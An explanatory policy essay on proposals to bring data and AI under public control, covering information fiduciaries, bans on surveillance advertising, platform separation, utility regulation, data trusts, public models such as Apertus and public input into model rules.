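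The package also delays the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. The rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. Negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the rules until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies can fairly object to rules that nobody has explained how to follow, but people who apply for jobs or loans in the meantime will go without protections their representatives had already approved.

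More than 120 civil society groups called the package the largest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Many also blamed lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, calculated that the technology industry was spending €151 million a year lobbying the EU, up from €113 million two years earlier. The spending is good evidence that the industry tried to influence the EU, but not that it succeeded, since many European governments and small companies also wanted simpler rules.

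One of the proposed changes would instead restrict companies that collect data. The Commission wants to require browsers to send people's tracking choices to websites automatically, and websites to obey them. The signal would resemble California's opt-out signal and let people refuse tracking once instead of on every site. News publishers, which depend on advertising, would not have to obey it.

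## Proposals to bring data and AI under public control

Judges and regulators have so far dealt with large technology companies mostly one at a time, under existing laws. Scholars and campaigners have proposed new laws and public institutions that would go further. Most of these proposals would disrupt only one or two of the steps by which automation leads to unaccountable power, so even a well-designed proposal can disappoint if the problem lies at a different step.

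### Duties of loyalty

The law treats doctors and lawyers as fiduciaries, people who must put a client's interests ahead of their own. A patient with a drinking problem, for example, can expect a doctor not to sell that information to a brewery. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, introduced the idea of "information fiduciaries" in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014) as a way to protect privacy without violating the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech.

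Balkin's later essay *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* proposes that companies owe their users duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty. According to the abstract, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *Fiduciaries* (2020), these duties would follow the data, so anyone who received it would have to accept them too. The government would also need a warrant to get data from an information fiduciary, which could close much of the market in which American agencies buy location records.

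A duty of loyalty would apply to the second link, the step from records to a business. A company could still keep records but could not use them against the people they describe. For example, it would clearly breach this duty if it used what someone told its chatbot about her debts to steer her towards the lender that pays the company the highest commission. Hartzog (2023), a law professor who gave the US Senate written advice on AI, argues that companies deploying language models should owe people stronger duties the more those people expose themselves to the models.

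The best-known critics of treating platforms as information fiduciaries are Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and the law professor David Pozen. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), they warn that the idea encourages complacency about platforms' power. Their summary, *Symposium*, gives three main reasons why Facebook is unlike a doctor. Its directors already owe duties to shareholders, who profit when the company exploits its users. It doesn't need to track people across the internet to let them talk to their friends. And most users don't understand the relationship well enough to approve its terms.

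Balkin replies that the duties are consistent with what managers owe shareholders. This seems legally right, because directors already have to obey pollution rules that reduce profits, but it doesn't answer the point about incentives. As long as advertisers supply nearly all of Meta's revenue, the company will have a reason to interpret "loyalty" as narrowly as a court allows. Khan and Pozen note that Balkin has ruled out dismantling the advertising business. Richards, Hartzog and Francis, in *A Concrete Proposal For Data Loyalty*, try to reduce the vagueness with a model law that adds specific duties to the general one, and the specific duties would probably constrain companies more.

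Nobody has tested broad fiduciary duties for data on a large platform. In *Data Controllers as Data Fiduciaries*, Wilson and Reid describe two American attempts, the Data Care Act of 2018 and a 2022 privacy bill that included a duty of loyalty. Neither passed, and both left it unclear which companies the duties would cover. Wilson and Reid would apply them to any company that decides why and how to process personal data, and require any company that claimed to be exempt to prove it. India's 2023 data protection law already calls such companies "data fiduciaries", but it doesn't impose a general duty of loyalty.

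### Bans on behavioural advertising

A ban on surveillance-based advertising would break the second link more directly by removing the most profitable use of the records. *Time to Ban Surveillance-Based Advertising* (2021), a report by the Norwegian Consumer Council, argues that enforcing privacy law case by case is slow and usually happens after the damage is done.

The Banning Surveillance Advertising Act, introduced in the US Congress in 2022 but never passed, would have let companies that place advertisements target them only by broad location, such as a town, or by the content of the page, according to the Office of Rep. Schakowsky's *Banning Surveillance Advertising Act Summary*. A cookware shop could have advertised on a recipe site but not targeted that site's readers elsewhere. The FTC, state attorneys general and private citizens could have sued over violations.

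The obvious objection is the cost to businesses that advertise. *Benefits of Tailored Advertising* (2025), by the NAI, an advertising industry group, cites a survey in which 69% of small and medium-sized advertisers said they could not have started or sustained their business without targeted advertising. But people are bad at judging how a business would have done without something it always had, so the experiment at Meta is better evidence. It found that losing data from outside Meta's apps raised the median cost of an extra customer by 31%. That is a serious loss, but most businesses could survive it.

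A ban on behavioural targeting might also hurt publishers. In MediaPost's *Proposed Ban On Behavioral Targeting Draws Opposition From IAB, Others*, Castro, a critic of the bill, says advertisements matched to a page's content are "not a full replacement", especially for sites with small, diverse audiences. Kopp, a supporter, answers that there is little evidence they work less well than targeted ones. New America's *We Need to Rein In Surveillance Advertising* supports restrictions but says it is unclear whether news organisations could adapt.

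Ster, which sells advertising for the Dutch public broadcaster, stopped using tracking cookies in January 2020. Its digital revenue was 62% higher that month than a year earlier, and 79% higher in February. Ster had also built a better system for matching advertisements to programmes, and it kept money that had previously gone to middlemen. The result shows that a well-known publisher can manage without tracking, but it is weak evidence about small blogs. It also can't show what would happen under a general ban, because advertisers could no longer buy targeted space elsewhere and might spend more with publishers or spend less overall.

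The European Commission had a chance to go further when it proposed the Digital Fairness Act in November 2026. A consultancy had just finished a 570-page study for the Commission. According to Dachwitz's *Bei Online-Werbung versagt die europäische Tech-Regulierung* (2026), the study attributes most of the harms of online advertising to the market's dependence on personal data. The study also cites an estimate that advertisers may have lost a quarter of their EU advertising spending in 2025 to fraud, such as fake clicks by bots. The abstract of the European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026) adds that AI could worsen these problems.

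The proposed Digital Fairness Act would forbid advertisements based on profiling only if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the viewer is a minor, or if the profile uses sensitive data such as health or religion (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Much of this already applies to online platforms. The Commission's impact assessment had preferred a wider ban on advertisements that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but the Act's article on advertising omits it. In *Eine verpasste Chance* (2026), Dachwitz calls the proposal a missed opportunity that leaves tracking and data trading untouched. Parliament and the member states can still change the proposal.

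*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a stricter American proposal, offers state legislators a model law on chatbots. It would stop companies from using chats to choose advertisements, from training on minors' chats, and from training on adults' chats without clear consent. Refusing consent could take no more steps than giving it, and a company could not charge more or offer a worse service to people who refused.

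The bill defines a chat log so broadly that it seems to include the message a user has just typed. If so, OpenAI could not show a cookware advertisement to a user who asks how to season a frying pan, even if it stored nothing about them. The 2022 bill would have allowed the equivalent advertisement on a recipe site. A ban that covered only earlier chats would prevent most of the surveillance and still let companies fund free chatbots with advertising.

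### Separating platforms from the businesses that use them

In *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019), Khan proposes that dominant platforms be barred from competing with the businesses that depend on them. Amazon could run a marketplace or sell its own goods there, but not both. The rule is meant to address a marketplace owner's ability to see which of its sellers' products are doing well and copy them.

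American railways provide a precedent. They once mined coal and also carried their competitors' coal, so they could charge those competitors more or leave them short of wagons. In 1906 Congress banned railways from carrying most goods they produced or owned. Three years later the Supreme Court left a large loophole by ruling that a railway could still carry coal from a company in which it only held shares.

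From February 2019, India barred foreign-owned online marketplaces from selling the goods of companies in which they held a stake. Amazon reduced its indirect stake in Cloudtail, a big seller, and Cloudtail returned to the site. Internal documents that Reuters published in 2021 showed that two sellers with indirect Amazon investment made about 35% of the site's Indian sales in early 2019. Separation rules like India's therefore need a strict definition of ownership and a regulator that can trace ownership through complicated company structures.

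Applied to AI, the same principle could stop Amazon, Google and Microsoft from selling cloud services to AI companies while developing rival models. But Google's models are serious competitors to OpenAI's and Anthropic's partly because Google designs its own chips and runs its own data centres. Separating its model business from its chips and data centres could weaken one of the few companies able to challenge the leaders. Supporters can reply that an independent Google model company could rent the same computers at the market price. That might work, but the new company would need outside investors willing to pay for training. The case is stronger for a narrower rule that stops a cloud company from using confidential information about its customers to improve its own models.

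Separation also does nothing about the recording. An independent Amazon marketplace would still know what its customers buy.

### Public-utility rules

Some networks are too expensive to duplicate, so governments let one company run them under regulation. A water company, for example, usually has to serve everyone in its area on equal terms and at regulated prices. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman recommend similar rules for cloud computing and AI models in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Such rules would accept market concentration but try to prevent the loss of public control that may follow from it.

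A traditional regulator allows a company to earn

operating costs + depreciation + (allowed return × capital invested).

Suppose a data centre company has invested $10 billion in equipment that lasts five years, so depreciation is $2 billion a year. It spends another $1 billion a year on electricity and staff, and the regulator allows an 8% return on the investment, or $0.8 billion. The company is then allowed to collect $3.8 billion a year from customers. If its investors would accept a 6% return, every unnecessary $1 billion spent on equipment earns them an extra $20 million a year. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described this incentive to overbuild in 1962.

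Price regulation is even harder in AI than in water supply. The regulator would have to guess how quickly chips lose their value, and a mistake could bankrupt the company or leave customers overcharged. A slow regulator might also protect an old supplier from a cheaper new one. A government could avoid most of these problems by letting the price move and requiring cloud companies to offer the same terms to all AI developers, including their competitors. The order requiring Google to share its European search data at cost plus a limited return applies utility pricing to a narrower product.

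### Data trusts and cooperatives

Anna and Ben, the hypothetical pair whose separate sales exposed each other's data, would have done better to bargain together. They would have refused any offer below $250, the value they placed on their privacy, and the platform would have bought nothing because the information was worth only $200 to it. A data cooperative tries to bargain this way for thousands of members. It would weaken the second and third links by giving people power over the price and use of their records.

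MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, lets members store health data and choose which research projects may use it. The arrangement suits medical research because researchers usually need consent and detailed records. In advertising, however, a company that can't get a member's data can often predict her behaviour from data about people who never joined, so a small cooperative has little bargaining power. A large one is hard to build when joining takes effort and each member gains little.

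A public trust could avoid the recruitment problem by acting for everyone. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a national trust that would collect text and images from the internet, license them to commercial AI developers and take a share of the developers' revenue. An independent board would set conditions, such as safety audits, and the money could support the artists, writers and websites whose work was used to train the models. Canada already does something similar by charging a levy on blank recording media and giving the money to musicians.

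The difficulty is that developers can collect the same web pages themselves. Chan and colleagues think a general ban on scraping is impractical because researchers and archives also do it, so the trust would need to offer developers incentives and check that those who signed up used only its data. They suggest three kinds of check:

- The trust would hide secret pairs of inputs and answers in the data. A model trained on the data should give the secret answers when the trust tries the inputs.
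- The developer would save copies of the model during training, and the trust would repeat selected stages to confirm that its data produced the later copies.
- The company whose computers ran the finished model would compare it with the model the trust had checked.

A developer could get around the first check by training on the trust's data combined with its own. The second requires a lot of computing power and has no formal guarantee of security. The third depends on an outside cloud provider, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon are their own cloud providers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses.

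They warned in 2023 that the trust would lose bargaining power if models learned more from data generated by other models, and advised setting it up early. Models now learn more from such data, but a trust would still have data to sell, particularly in smaller languages. Researchers working with Norway's National Library found in 2024 that copyrighted books and newspapers improved Norwegian language models, although fiction may have made them worse. Measurements like these could help a trust decide whom to pay.

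In Toronto, Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed a trust to govern data from a new district full of sensors. Critics objected that the company was designing the body meant to control its own project. Sidewalk dropped the trust in 2019 and the project in 2020.

### Publicly funded models and computers

A government can also build AI itself. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. The developers excluded websites that had asked AI companies not to collect their text, including older copies of their pages. Anyone can inspect the data, reproduce the training or use the model commercially. This openness counters the secrecy around AI development, and the model gives public bodies an alternative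 to renting one from an American or Chinese company.

Apertus was well behind the best commercial models when it came out. Training it took about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, based on a common rule of thumb that multiplies weights by tokens by six. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released two months earlier, took 5 × 10²⁶, or roughly 80 times as many. A small country can't close that gap by being more efficient. Switzerland also trained Apertus on Nvidia chips, so it still depended on the main chip supplier.

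Supporters can fairly answer that a public model can be useful without being the best. A town hall that translates letters or summarises planning applications may care more about where its data goes than about a model's skill at advanced mathematics. But this argument is weaker now that the town hall could run a good open-weight model only months behind the leaders. Apertus's remaining advantages are its training data, which outsiders can check, and the engineers who learned how to build it.

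Marciniak argues that universities need enough computing power to test companies' claims without depending on the firms they are evaluating, and that free cloud credits may steer researchers towards topics that suit the supplier. The United States has combined public and corporate support in its National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in January 2024 with $30 million of support from Nvidia and $20 million of credits from Microsoft. Researchers who want to publish findings critical of Microsoft would be safer using computing power that it didn't donate. An official task force had recommended $2.6 billion of public money over six years.

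### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Companies and their critics both say they want to democratise AI, but they often mean different things. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) distinguish four goals.

| Goal | Example | What a company can still decide alone |
|---|---|---|
| Wider use | A free chatbot | How the chatbot behaves and what happens to the chats |
| Wider development | Open weights that anyone can adapt | Whether to release the next model |
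| Shared profits | A royalty paid into a fund for artists | Which models to build |
| Shared governance | A public vote or a law on acceptable uses | Whatever the vote or law leaves open |

A free chatbot can reach a billion people without giving any of them a say in its rules. Only shared governance comes close to democratic control, and it can conflict with other goals, such as wide access, because the public might decide to restrict a particular model. Seger and colleagues therefore reject the assumption that releasing a model is always the democratic choice.

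### Asking the public how models should behave

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let about 1,000 American adults help write rules for a language model. Anthropic was already training its models with a "constitution", a list of principles the model uses to judge and improve its own answers. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, participants submitted 1,127 statements proposing rules and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals through Polis, an online tool that groups people by how they vote.

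Polis sorted participants into two groups with different opinions, but the groups agreed on most statements. The researchers kept rules with broad support in both groups, removed duplicates and rewrote the rest for training. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public put more emphasis on balanced information and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities.

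Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's rules and another on its own. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. They also expressed similar political views, but the model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and disability. However, the participants were all American, the researchers decided which statements to merge, and keeping only widely supported rules avoided the disputes that a political process is meant to settle.

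The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. In March 2024 the company took a principle on disability rights from the public's list and added it to Claude 3's constitution. The much longer constitution it published in January 2026 was mainly the work of its own staff. In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams $100,000 each to test methods of public input. In August 2025 it compared the written rules for its models with the views of about 1,000 people from several countries and found broad agreement. Where people disagreed, it changed some rules but rejected other changes, including one on tailored political content.

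In all these cases, the company chose the questions and could ignore the answers. Facebook gave its users more power from 2009, when they could vote on changes to its policies and the result was binding if 30% of them took part. In December 2012 about 88% of voters opposed a set of changes that included abolishing the votes. Only 668,000 of more than a billion users had voted, so Facebook made the changes.

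A government can give public input more force by using it to shape legislation. In March 2024, Taiwan brought together about 450 citizens online to discuss fraud and false information, including fake celebrity endorsements made with AI. Their support helped produce a law that July requiring large platforms to verify advertisers. Because the citizens only advised, the legislature is clearly responsible if the law works badly.

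The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich would probably prefer the Taiwanese arrangement to the corporate ones, though he is sceptical of broad participation. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), he argues that much of AI doesn't need special democratic approval, and that legislatures, courts and regulators already govern it. He adds that participation takes time, so people with two jobs and small children will have less say than retired people and activists. Participants may also overlook groups who aren't present, and a majority can support an unjust rule. He would rather make existing public agencies more accountable and effective.

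His point about unequal time is convincing, although organisers can reduce the problem by choosing participants at random and paying them. His claim that new forms of participation are redundant depends on existing institutions doing their job. Mansell, Durach and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech Power and Governing Uses of Data*, point out that no legislature considered whether people should get their news through personalised filters designed to sell them things. Companies had built that system before anyone voted on it. Citizens' assemblies could help legislators notice such choices earlier, but a regulator with enough staff and the power to inspect a model would do more to control it.

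### Where the remedies conflict

Sharing data can help competitors but expose the people the data describes, as the dispute over Google's European search records showed. Balkin would require platforms to work with rival apps only if the apps' developers accept the same duties to users as the platforms. This would keep a careless company from getting the data, but each extra audit and legal duty takes a larger share of a start-up's revenue than of Microsoft's.

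Strict privacy rules can favour companies that already hold data, as the GDPR did at least for a time. The model chatbot bill would reduce that advantage because it also restricts how a company uses the records it already has. In most cases, it would stop Google from using a person's emails or searches to shape a chatbot's answers unless that person asked for something that required them and consented. A new company without an email service would lose nothing under that rule.

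A public data trust would shift the danger of data misuse from companies to government. Chan and colleagues consider forcing companies such as Google and Meta to transfer citizens' data to the trust, and argue that public control would be better than private control. They also warn that a government could pressure the trust to provide data for an intelligence agency's model. A national collection of emails and searches would tempt such an agency far more than a collection of public web pages, so the trust would be safer if it never held private records.

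Releasing a model's weights openly reduces dependence on its developer, but the public cannot reverse the release later, because nobody can recall the copies. The public therefore has a stronger claim to be involved in deciding whether to release a very capable model this way than in deciding whether to offer it through the company's own servers.
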